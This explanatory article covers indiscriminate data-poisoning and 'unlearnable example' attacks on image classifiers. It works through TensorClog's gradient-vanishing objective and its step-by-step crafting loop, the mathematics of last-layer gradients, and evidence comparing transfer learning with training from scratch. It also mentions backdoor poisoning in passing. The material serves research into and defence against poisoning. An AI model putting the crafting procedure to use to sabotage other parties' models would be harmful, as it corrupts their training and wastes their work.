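# Indiscriminate poisoning attacks that stop neural networks from training

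## What does it mean to poison data so that a network learns nothing?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. In the indiscriminate form, the attacker wants the trained model to do badly on every kind of input. Researchers also call this an availability attack, a computer-security term for anything that denies legitimate users a working service. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

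Such attacks are possible because developers scrape pictures and text from the web with little human checking, or let a system learn from whatever its users send in. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish outsiders who leave corrupted files online for scrapers to collect from those who send them straight to a spam filter or a chatbot. Crude versions have already happened. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who mislabelled pictures of wheeled portable ovens to corrupt Google's image search. Those incidents changed what a system produced on certain subjects. Making a model fail at everything is harder, and the evidence on it comes from laboratory experiments.

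### One step of training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights, often millions of them. Training starts from some initial weights and repeats the same step thousands of times. The program takes a batch of labelled images, runs them through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. It then computes the training gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which gives the amount by which the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Finally it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

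$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w L(D, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $D$ the training data, $L$ the loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. Practical optimizers add refinements, such as averaging over recent gradients, but the data still enter only through the gradient. An attacker who can change only the data must therefore influence training through the gradient's size or direction. A zero gradient leaves the weights unchanged, while a gradient that points in an unhelpful direction moves them to bad values.

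The usual measure of an attack's success is test accuracy, the share of correct answers on clean images not used in training. The standard dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, so random guessing scores 10%. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, reaches 94.56% after ordinary training. Any attack can be judged against these two figures. A poisoned network that still scores 85% has learned most of what there was to learn. Scores below 10% are also possible, because a network can learn associations that are systematically wrong.

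### Aims, access and motives

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify particular test examples the attacker has chosen. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to give a label the attacker chose whenever a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and the model may remain highly accurate on clean data, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes.

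The effect of an indiscriminate attack depends on how much of the training set the attacker controls. Some attackers can only inject a small number of points into a clean dataset, though those points can look like anything. Their budget is the poisoning ratio, the number of injected points divided by the number of clean ones, and a typical value is 3%. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, regard this as the more realistic attack, since outsiders can seldom edit someone else's database. It is also hard to carry out, because all the clean examples remain in the training set and pull the weights towards a good solution at every step.

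Other attackers change every training image, or nearly every one, but only slightly, and they leave the labels alone. The perturbation bound, which limits the size of the change, is usually 8/255. Each colour value of a pixel can then shift by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, chose this bound because people cannot see changes of that size, and the paper's title has become the name for data treated in this way. Because no clean data remain to counteract the changes, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, write the poisoning ratio of such an attack as infinite.

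The natural candidate for someone who could alter every image in another party's training set is the owner of the images. Huang and colleagues consider a person who posts a selfie and does not want a company to train a face recognizer on it. The person must add the noise at upload, because they cannot revise the photo after someone has copied it, and the photo must still look good as a profile picture. Fowl and colleagues describe a social media company that perturbs all its users' pictures before displaying them, so that competitors who scrape the site get nothing of value. The company fits the assumption of total control much better than the individual does. Huang and colleagues grant that a person can treat only their own portion of the data, yet their main experiments perturb the whole training set.

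Whether such an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's goal. When Fowl and colleagues mixed poisoned images with clean ones, the resulting models performed about as well as models trained on the clean images alone. This is a complete success for someone protecting a photo album, because the photos contributed nothing, but it is close to a failure for a saboteur, because the victim still has a working model.

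Saboteurs can also poison data through user feedback. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) give the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users confirm or dispute its classifications. A malicious user could submit wrong labels over time. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, instead assume an insider who controls data preparation, or a compromised service that trains models for customers. Cinà and colleagues had doubted that last case because a customer who checks the accuracy of the returned model would reject a bad one. Their objection is fair if the saboteur needs to go unnoticed, but weaker if the aim is to waste the victim's time and computing budget.

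The perturbations can be identical whatever the motive. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unlearnable data from ordinary poisoning by its intent, which is to protect data rather than sabotage a model, but acknowledges that the same techniques could serve anti-competitive or malicious ends.

### The attacker's two-level problem

Both kinds of attacker face the same mathematical task. They choose the poison first, the victim then trains on it, and only afterwards does anyone measure the damage:

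$$\max_{P} \; L_{\text{test}}\big(w^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(P) \in \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(P, w)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's training, which finds the weights $w^*$ that minimise the loss on data containing the poison $P$. In the outer problem, the attacker picks the $P$ for which those weights do as badly as possible on test images. In practice the attacker does not have the victim's test set and uses a separate sample of clean data. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

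The obvious approach is to start with some poison and improve it by gradient steps, just as the victim improves the weights. The trouble is that the poison appears nowhere in the test loss. It acts only through the weights, so the derivative the attacker needs has two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial w^*} \cdot \frac{\partial w^*}{\partial P}$$

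An ordinary gradient computation gives the first factor. The second is how much the final weights change when one pixel of the poison changes, and Lu and colleagues observe that an attacker who ignores it gets a gradient of zero. The final weights result from thousands of updates, each of which uses the data and starts from the weights left by the previous one, so computing the second factor exactly requires differentiating through the entire chain. That computation yields only one improvement to the poison. The victim's training would then run differently, and the attacker would have to start over.

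### Before deep networks

Early attacks avoided the chain by targeting simpler models. Goldblum and colleagues recount that in 2008, before the mathematics was developed, researchers poisoned the spam filter SpamBayes by putting many words from legitimate mail into messages that the filter would learn from as spam. This raised the spam scores of legitimate mail. Attackers later used label flipping against support vector machines, mislabeling some of the training examples and changing nothing else. Choosing the best labels to flip is computationally intractable in general, so they relied on rules of thumb.

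Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used optimized points instead of flipped labels. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Its training problem is convex, which means roughly that it has a single minimum, and a known set of equations holds there. If the attacker moves one poisoned point slightly, the minimum shifts slightly too. The equations must still hold at the new minimum, so the attacker can calculate the shift by solving a linear system, without retraining. The attacker then moves the point in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the solution and repeats.

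On pairs of handwritten digits such as 7 against 1, one added point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack began with a copy of a 7 labelled as a 1 and gradually straightened its lower stroke until it looked more like a 1. The set-up favoured the attacker, though, because there were only 100 training images and the attacker knew all of them. Biggio and colleagues called this knowledge generally unrealistic but defended assuming it as a worst case.

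The same trick works on paper for any model whose training ends exactly at a minimum, where the training gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial P} = -H^{-1} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial P} \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}$$

with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a neural network this is where it breaks down. The matrix has as many entries as the number of weights squared, so ten million weights mean a hundred trillion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube. Network training also rarely stops at an exact minimum, and without one the formula gives the wrong answer.

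Muñoz-González and colleagues shortened the chain of updates by running gradient descent for only 60 to 200 steps in their experiments. They then traced the run backwards, recomputing earlier weights instead of storing them. When they controlled 15% of a spam detector's training data, the attack raised the error of simple linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a tiny network with ten hidden units to 25%. As a proof of concept, they also produced the first poison optimized through a whole convolutional network, long the standard type for images. Fowl and colleagues report that the method is ineffective against deep networks.

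The direct solution, which Fowl and colleagues called intractable for neural networks in 2021, has since become more tractable. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that computes exact gradients through complete training runs. The naive method would need terabytes of storage even for MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits. The algorithm instead keeps a few snapshots and retrains from the nearest one whenever it needs a missing state. For a run of 1,000 steps, splitting the run recursively into ten parts requires a few dozen snapshots and roughly four times the training.

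Exact gradients were not enough, because for ordinary training procedures they were often infinite or useless for improving the poison. Engstrom and colleagues first had to smooth the victim's training procedure, for example by changing how the network pools its features. They then replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) with poisoned ones, and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. They also trained a standard network on the same poison, which is a fairer test because a victim has no reason to train in a way that suits the attacker. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This is real damage for so small a share of the data, but the network still classifies about four in five images correctly. The method is also still hill-climbing, so it is not guaranteed to find the worst possible poison.

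Most attacks on neural networks replace the two-level problem with a simpler one. TensorClog, for instance, is designed to shrink the training gradient, while Gradient Canceling chooses a bad set of weights and adds data points so that training can settle there.

### What the attacker knows, and which weights the victim trains

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the victim's model and training procedure. A white-box attack requires full knowledge, a grey-box attack requires some, and a black-box attack requires none. An attacker who lacks the victim's model trains a surrogate model and crafts the poison against that, which sometimes produces poison that also works on the victim's model. In the spam and malware experiments of Muñoz-González and colleagues, poison made against one linear classifier worked about as well on another and did noticeable harm to a small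 network, but poison made against the network did much less harm to the linear classifiers.

Papers label the attacker's knowledge differently. Cinà and colleagues use only "white-box" and "black-box", and count an attacker with partial knowledge as black-box. A black-box attacker may still know the training data. Fowl and colleagues use the term for a poisoner who does not know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training routine, but who has edited every image the victim will train on.

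How the victim trains the network matters as much. Training from scratch means starting from random weights and training all of them. Many developers instead download a network already trained on a large dataset. Most of its layers form a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a last layer predicts the label from that list. The developer can then freeze the extractor and train only a new last layer, which is called linear-head training, or update all the downloaded weights, which is called full fine-tuning.

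Researchers use "fine-tuning" to mean different things. Cinà and colleagues use it for training a classifier on top of a frozen feature extractor. Lu and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on feature extractors, also freeze the extractor, but they reserve "fine-tuning" for cases where pretraining and the final task share a dataset. They say "transfer learning" when the datasets differ, and note in a footnote that usage varies. Many other researchers mean updating every weight. For ResNet-18, a claim to have defeated "fine-tuning" could therefore refer to training about eleven million weights or only the 5,130 in a new last layer for ten classes on top of its 512 features.

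### Two ways for training to fail

People say that an attack "stops training" when they mean one of two quite different events, and the training loss is what separates them.

In one kind of failure, the training loss stays high and the weights hardly move, so the network performs about as badly as it did before training, on both the training images and new ones. Shen, Zhu and Ma (2019) designed TensorClog to produce this result, and they report that on CIFAR-10 it raised the final training loss by 300% and the test error by 272%. These are relative increases, so a test error of 10% would become about 37%, still well below the 90% that guessing would give.

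Li and colleagues test a related idea, which is to make neurons "die". In many networks, a unit's output and derivative are both zero whenever its input is negative, so a unit that always receives negative input passes no gradient back. They added 200 synthetic images to the 60,000 of MNIST and trained for five passes over the data. In most conditions accuracy ended at about 86–88%, against 96% without poison, so the poison slowed or weakened learning but did not stop it. When they used ten times as much poison, spread over all ten digits, the network started badly but recovered to nearly the accuracy it reached without poison. They ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

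In the other case, training appears to go perfectly. The loss falls towards zero, the weights change, and the network labels its training images correctly, but its accuracy on clean test images is very low. Huang and colleagues produced this result with error-minimizing noise, perturbations that make each training image trivially easy to fit. They trained four network designs on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy on clean images ranged from 13% to 29%, depending on the design and the form of the noise. A ResNet-18, which scores about 95% after clean training, scored 20% when every training image carried its own noise pattern.

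A small gradient can mean that training has stalled, or that the loss is near zero and there is nothing left to correct. Fowl and colleagues group TensorClog and error-minimizing noise together as attacks that make the gradient vanish. If the loss does not fall, a developer will notice within minutes and look for the cause. If it falls as expected, the loss gives no sign of a problem. Testing on images set aside from the same scraped collection may not reveal the problem either, since those images could carry the same perturbations. The developer would need clean images from another source.

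## How can poisoned data drive the training gradient to zero?

Shen and colleagues designed TensorClog to protect users' privacy from internet companies that collect their data and train neural networks on it. The poison lowers the trained network's accuracy, which gives companies less reason to collect the data. It also raises the final training loss, which Shen and colleagues argued prevents the network from learning what is private in the pictures. The poisoned pictures look almost the same as the originals, so users can still share them. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2022) suggests that users could apply TensorClog in a smartphone's gallery app just before posting a photo.

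The argument about training loss is the weakest of the three because the loss is an average, and a network with a high average loss may still have memorised particular people's pictures.

Engineers already knew that a network's design could unintentionally make its gradients vanish. A program computes the gradient backwards through the network, multiplying derivatives layer by layer. Older networks often used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose derivative is never more than 1/4. Ten such factors multiply to less than one in a million, so the early layers barely learned. Modern designs largely avoid this problem, but TensorClog tries to cause it deliberately, by changing only the pictures, in a network that would otherwise train well.

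### The objective

The attack looks for perturbations that make the gradient small and keep the images close to the originals. As Ramirez and colleagues describe it, the objective has this form:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \big\| \nabla_w L(x+\delta,\, y;\, w) \big\| \; + \; \lambda \, d(x+\delta,\, x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the clean images, $y$ for their labels and $\delta$ for the perturbations. The first term is the norm of the training gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The second term measures the distance between the poisoned and clean images, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The weights $w$ include only those the victim will train, which in linear-head training are those of the last layer.

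This formula does not depend on the outcome of training, so the attacker does not have to simulate the victim's run. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, therefore call TensorClog a heuristic for avoiding the two-level problem. The reasoning is that if the gradient is almost zero at the victim's starting weights, the first update barely changes them, so the gradient stays almost zero at the next update and at later ones. But small changes can add up over thousands of updates, and the formula contains no measure of accuracy on clean images, so the attacker can achieve a small gradient without harming the victim's model.

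### The crafting loop

Fowl and colleagues rebuilt TensorClog inside their own crafting procedure so that they could compare it with a rival attack. With TensorClog's objective in place, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take a network, the clean images and their labels. Fowl and colleagues used a ResNet-18 that they had already trained on clean data.
2. Add a random perturbation to every image, within the perturbation bound.
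3. Apply data augmentation, meaning random alterations such as crops and flips, because the victim will probably do the same in training.
4. Run the images through the network and compute the training gradient, as in an ordinary training step.
5. Leave the weights alone. Compute how the gradient's norm would respond to a small change in each pixel, and move the pixels in the direction that lowers it.
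6. Trim any perturbation that now exceeds the bound.
7. Return to step 3. After 240 rounds, start again from new random perturbations, and after eight such starts keep the best result.

The original attack discourages visible changes through the distance term, whereas Fowl and colleagues cap the change to each pixel. Another difference is that the original attack relies on knowing the pretrained weights and the starting values of the new last layer, so the attacker can compute the gradient at the point where the victim will start training.

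Step 5 is the unusual one, because it takes the derivative of a derivative. For the squared norm, the direction in which to move the pixels comes from

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x} \|g\|^2 = 2 \left( \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \right)^{\!\top} g, \qquad g = \nabla_w L$$

The matrix $\partial g / \partial x$ has a row for every weight and a column for every pixel, so it is far too large to store. But standard software can compute its product with $g$ directly, using a few times the computation of an ordinary gradient. The attacker does not have to invert a matrix or backpropagate through a training run.

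### What the last layer's gradient is made of

In linear-head training, the gradient has a short exact formula. Let $h$ be the list of features that the extractor produces for one image, and $W$ the weights of the last layer, with one row per class. The layer computes a score for each class, $z = Wh$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

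The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $L = -\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. It is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. To find its gradient, start with how $p_c$ responds to the scores. *FixNorm* (2021), a paper on how weight decay affects training, works through the two cases:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j} = -p_c\,p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

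The derivative of $-\log p_c$ with respect to $p_c$ is $-1/p_c$. Multiplying by it gives $p_c - 1$ for the correct class and $p_j$ for every other class. If $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, both cases fit into one expression, $p - y$. This is the prediction error. Finally, raising the weight that connects feature $i$ to class $k$ by a small amount raises the score $z_k$ by that amount times $h_i$. So

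$$\nabla_W L = (p - y)\,h^{\top}$$

In words, the gradient is a table in which every entry is one class's error times one feature. Mathematicians call such a table an outer product. *The Outer Product Structure of Neural Network Derivatives* (2018) finds the same pattern in the hidden layers of a feedforward network, where an error signal passed back from later layers multiplies the layer's inputs. For the last layer, the norm of the table is just the product of two lengths:

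$$\|\nabla_W L\| = \|p-y\| \cdot \|h\|$$

Suppose a network has two classes, an image's features are (2, 1), and the last layer has no bias and all its weights are zero. Both scores are then zero, so each class gets a probability of 0.5. The errors are −0.5 for the correct class and 0.5 for the other, which form a vector of length 0.707. The feature vector has length 2.236. Multiplying the two lengths gives 1.58, the size of the gradient for the last layer's weights. The table compares this starting point with two ways an attacker can make the gradient smaller.

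| | Features | Probability of correct class | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.58 |
| Features ten times smaller | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.158 |
| Confident, correct prediction | (2, 1) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The confident network has the smallest gradient of the three, and it is the one that already classifies the image correctly.

### Small features

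For a batch of images, the gradient is the sum or average of these tables, one per image. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026), which studies how to choose training answers for a language model, writes the gradient as the transposed feature matrix times the error matrix. The total can approach zero because the features are small, the errors are small, or large contributions cancel.

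A gradient-vanishing attack needs small features to stall training, because they make each image's own gradient small while its loss stays high. A newly added last layer also makes small features more likely. Its starting weights are usually small random numbers, which produce nearly equal probabilities for almost any image. The attacker can therefore do little to change the errors and can lower the gradient norm more easily by shrinking the features.

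But shrinking the features alone does less damage than the loss suggests. Suppose the poison makes every image's features ten times smaller and keeps their proportions. Each update then changes the weights a tenth as much, and the features they multiply are also a tenth as large, so the scores on the poisoned images move only a hundredth as far and the training loss hardly falls. But the clean test images have full-size features, and the network picks the class with the highest score, so it can still classify them correctly even when the lead is narrow.

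If the last layer starts at zero, has no bias and trains by the plain update rule, the effect on test accuracy is exactly that of training on clean images with a learning rate one hundred times lower. To see why, define $V = W/10$, the weights that would give clean images the scores that the poisoned images now receive. Each update to $W$ then changes $V$ by

$$-\frac{\eta}{100}\,(p-y)\,h^{\top}$$

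where $h$ is the clean features. This is ordinary training with a smaller $\eta$. On a clean test image, $W$ produces ten times the scores that $V$ does, which leaves their order unchanged.

Random starting weights make the victim's training somewhat harder. The learned part of the layer's weights must first become larger than the random part, which takes about ten times as many updates as it would on clean images. A developer could still train for longer or raise the learning rate. Popular optimizers such as Adam partly compensate automatically, because they scale each step by the typical size of recent gradients. To do lasting harm, the poison has to change the proportions of the features as well as their size, so that the last layer can no longer tell one class from another.

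### Small errors

The error term in the gradient shrinks when the network already predicts the right labels, an effect that error-minimizing noise exploits. An attacker who only minimises the gradient norm can also shrink the errors by accident, because a tenfold cut in the errors lowers the objective as much as a tenfold cut in the features.

The weights used to craft the poison probably influence which of the two happens. The ResNet-18 that Fowl and colleagues used had already learned the clean images, so its errors were small from the start, and the most direct way to shrink the gradient further may have been to make easy images easier. That might be one reason their version did only modest damage to networks trained from scratch. TensorClog's own results look different. Shen and colleagues report a higher training loss, which small errors alone could not produce.

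### Cancellation between images

If the training data also contains an identical copy of the example image with the opposite label, each image has a loss of 0.693 and a gradient of norm 1.58 at zero weights. The errors on the two images have opposite signs, so their gradients sum to zero. The loss stays high on both images, as it does with small features, but here the individual gradients are not small. If the two images land in different batches, they push the weights in opposite directions at separate steps.

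An attacker who can't change the labels can get a similar result by giving images of different classes the same features. Every image's table then has the same $h$, so the sum is the total error times $h$. If each class has the same number of images, the total error is zero when the network gives every class the same probability. Batches are rarely perfectly balanced, so the weights still change slightly, but the changes carry no information about which image belongs to which class.

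Gradient Canceling also relies on cancellation, adding points whose gradients offset the gradient of the clean data. Some cancellation occurs in all successful training, because a network that has settled at a minimum still makes errors on some images, and the gradients from those images cancel out. A zero gradient is harmful only when the network classifies badly at the weights where it occurs.

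A gradient does not have to be small to be useless. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) compared the gradients that clean CIFAR-10 images and their perturbed versions produce in a ResNet-18, using several kinds of unlearnable examples. Within ten passes over the perturbed data, the two averaged gradients were nearly perpendicular. A small step along the gradient from the perturbed images then leaves the loss on clean images almost unchanged, so a network can keep learning from the perturbed images and get almost no better at the clean ones.

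### What a bias term changes

Most last layers also have a bias for each class, a number that the network adds to that class's score for every image. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) notes that the bias can be treated as the weight on an extra feature whose value is always 1. Perturbing the image cannot shrink this feature because its value doesn't depend on the image.

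In the example, the features become (2, 1, 1) and the starting norm rises to 1.73. Making the two real features ten times smaller now lowers the norm only to 0.72, and even setting them to zero would leave it at 0.707. An attacker who handles one image at a time can get below 0.707 only by reducing the error, which means making the image easier to classify. The bias thus pushes the attack towards small gradients that do not keep the loss high.

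The bias gradient gives the victim very little, though. The bias is the same for every image, so it can only capture how common each class is, which doesn't help in CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. Once the model gives each class a probability of 10%, the bias gradients cancel over the whole dataset and the loss stays at $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. An attacker who minimises the gradient norm over a large balanced batch, instead of image by image, benefits from the same cancellation and largely avoids the floor on the gradient norm.

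### How well TensorClog worked

Shen and colleagues measured rises of 300% in training loss and 272% in test error on CIFAR-10, so the loss was four times as high as without poison and the error 3.72 times as high. The severity depends on the starting values. A classifier with a very low error would still be usable, but an error of 24%, which is possible when a frozen extractor suits the new images poorly, would rise to 89%, about as bad as guessing. Similarly, a loss of 0.1 would rise to 0.4, still far below the 2.30 of uniform guessing, while a loss of 0.58 would rise to about 2.30.

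The images changed little. Shen and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.9905 between the poisoned and clean versions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The index, usually abbreviated SSIM, compares two pictures in small windows and averages the results. In each window it uses the mean brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$, which reflects contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$, which measures whether the two versions get lighter and darker in the same places:

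$$\text{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero in dark or flat areas. If we ignore them, random noise added to a patch of a photo gives a score of 0.9905 when the noise's standard deviation is about 14% of the patch's own. Such noise is hard to see in a busy texture and easier to see in a plain sky, where the constants also matter more. Unlike a perturbation bound, an average similarity does not limit the change to any single pixel, so we can't tell from a score of 0.9905 whether TensorClog altered images more or less freely than later attacks that kept each pixel's change within 8/255.

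Shen and colleagues also tested attackers with limited information and an application that started from models pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Ramirez and colleagues report that the attack becomes much less effective when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the victim's set-up.

Fowl and colleagues argue that the attack is of limited use because Shen and colleagues tested it only in transfer learning with a known feature extractor. Fowl and colleagues had a stake in this criticism, since they were presenting a rival attack. Even in that setting, small features are a reason for caution, because they can let a classifier slowly improve while the loss barely changes.

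Someone who controls the model instead of the data can target the gradient more directly. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) does this for language models whose weights the developer intends to release. The developer cannot see or edit the data that others will later use to teach the model a forbidden skill, so the method uses separate stand-in data to build resistance into the weights before release. It targets the derivatives of the network's gates, components that control how much of a signal passes through, because later training on the forbidden subject would have to update the model through them.

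## Why was this attack built for transfer learning, and does it work from scratch?

TensorClog minimises the gradient at one particular set of weights, so the attacker has to know or guess those weights. Ramirez and colleagues list five things the attack depends on:

- input-output pairs, meaning the training images and their labels
- the architecture of the victim's model
- the pretrained weights
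- the rule that initialises the trainable layer, such as drawing small random numbers with a given spread
- the values that layer actually starts with

The list includes only one trainable layer because it assumes linear-head training. Like Cinà and colleagues, Ramirez and colleagues count an attacker with partial knowledge as black-box. They do not say how much weaker the attack becomes when the attacker lacks each item.

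Most of the items on this list are easy to get. The owner of the data already has the images. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) points out that an attacker who cannot see the finished model can still easily obtain its feature extractor. They only have to guess which public model the developer started from. The initialisation rule is often a software library's default. Labels are harder to get, because someone posting a photo does not know whether a scraper will file it under a person's name or under "beach". The victim's computer draws the starting values at random, and outsiders normally cannot see them.

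In theory, those last two gaps need not matter much. With ten classes, small starting weights give every class a probability near 0.1. The error vector therefore has length $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.95$, whichever class is correct and whatever the exact starting weights are. This makes the gradient norm for one image about 0.95 times the length of its feature vector. An attacker who only shrinks features doesn't need the labels or the starting weights, but one who also exploits the prediction errors needs both.

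### What a frozen extractor gives the attacker

In linear-head training, an image has the same features at the last update as at the first. The attacker can compute them once and know them for the whole run, which makes it possible to limit how far training can get. The error vector is never longer than $\sqrt{2}$, the length it has when the network puts all its probability on one wrong class. Suppose the poison keeps every feature vector shorter than $r$, and the last layer has no bias and follows the plain update rule. Each update then moves the weights by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\eta r$. After $T$ updates, the scores of a poisoned image have changed by at most

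$$\sqrt{2}\,\eta\,T\,r^2$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 updates, this limit is 1 when $r$ is about 0.027. The feature vector of the example image, (2, 1), has length 2.24, so the attacker would have to make the vector about 84 times shorter. That is hard to do with a perturbation people cannot see, but the attacker can check in advance whether the poison achieves it.

The attacker also has fewer numbers to control in transfer learning. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 image with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 values to adjust, and ResNet-18 reduces the image to 512 features. If the victim trains every weight, the attacker has to use the same 3,072 values to shrink a gradient with about eleven million entries. This comparison is only suggestive, since the perturbation bound also limits how far each value can move.

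Fixed features help targeted attackers too. In a feature collision attack, the attacker perturbs a training image until its features nearly match those of a chosen test image from another class. The last layer receives only the features, so once it has learned the poisoned image's label, it tends to give the test image the same label. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) tested this on InceptionV3, a large pretrained network, by freezing every layer but the last and training a new last layer to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned image was enough to cause the intended misclassification in all 1,099 runs, each with a different target. A 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning, according to the paper.

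### What changes when the victim trains every weight

Several features of training from scratch should weaken TensorClog. Nobody appears to have tested each one separately, so the explanations below are inferences from how networks train. The relevant experiments follow.

The most obvious difference in training from scratch is that the attacker has no pretrained weights to download. All the weights start as random numbers, and there is no reason to expect a perturbation that shrinks the features of one random network to shrink those of another. This cannot be the whole explanation, because other attacks ruin networks trained from scratch even though the attacker does not know the starting weights.

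The features also change at every step, and we can see why that matters in a small network that takes a two-pixel image and computes one feature, $h = v_1x_1 + v_2x_2$, and one score, $z = wh$, with weights $v = (1, -1)$ and $w = 1$. A clean image with pixels (1, 0.96) has a feature of 0.04. The attacker raises the second pixel to 0.99, a change just inside the 8/255 bound, and the feature falls to 0.01.

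The prediction is close to an even guess, so the error is about −0.5. The gradient for $w$ is the error times the feature, or −0.005. With $v$ frozen and a learning rate of 0.1, the update barely changes $w$, from 1 to 1.0005. But the gradient for $v$ is the error times $w$ times the pixels, or (−0.5, −0.495), which is much larger. If the victim also trains $v$, one update changes it to (1.05, −0.9505) and raises the poisoned image's feature from 0.01 to 0.109, which is larger than the clean image's feature was before the attack.

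The attacker could not make the pixels small, because the bound allows only slight changes. They could only make the pixels cancel under one setting of $v$, and the first update changed $v$. To shrink the gradient for $v$ as well, the attacker would have to reduce the error, as with a bias term. Real networks have many layers, which give the attacker more options, but the same difficulty applies to the weights nearest the pixels.

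Normalisation layers should make things worse for the attacker. ResNet-18 applies batch normalisation after each of its convolutions, the operations that combine neighbouring pixels or features. For a value $u$ inside the network, the layer computes

$$\text{BN}(u) = \gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that value over the current batch, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $c$ is a tiny constant. If the poison makes $u$ ten times smaller in every image, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also become ten times smaller, and the fraction hardly changes. The layer also magnifies small differences between images that the attacker has made nearly alike. A frozen extractor normally uses a mean and variance stored during pretraining, so there the shrinkage survives.

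Optimizers such as Adam partly compensate for small gradients when a developer trains only a linear head. They also do this when the developer trains from scratch, and they can do it for many more weights.

### Evidence from targeted attacks

The most direct comparisons of transfer learning and training from scratch come from research on targeted poisoning. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched sets of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images for the smallest subset that made the attack succeed by itself. About 90% of the poisons belonged to that subset in transfer learning, but only 8% did when the victim trained from scratch. They argue that this is because poisons in transfer learning have to match only the gradient of the last layer, while poisons in training from scratch have to match a gradient with far more dimensions, which small perturbations can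 seldom do.

The explanation is plausible, but the two percentages don't test it well because they come from different attacks. The transfer-learning poisons were made with Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target's features with those of the poisons, and the from-scratch poisons with Gradient Matching, which imitates the gradient of a mislabelled target. The percentages are also not success rates. From scratch, 460 of the 500 poisons could not make the attack work even when used together, which suggests that most were useless. A figure of 90% is harder to interpret, since it could mean that nearly every poison is effective or that the attack needs hundreds of them.

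Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, 2021) ran the same attacks on transfer learning and on training from scratch, poisoning 1% of the training images each time. For transfer learning, they separated the results for frozen extractors the attacker knew from those for frozen extractors of a different design. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10. Convex polytope is the forerunner of Bullseye Polytope.

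| Attack | Frozen extractor, known | Frozen extractor, unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |

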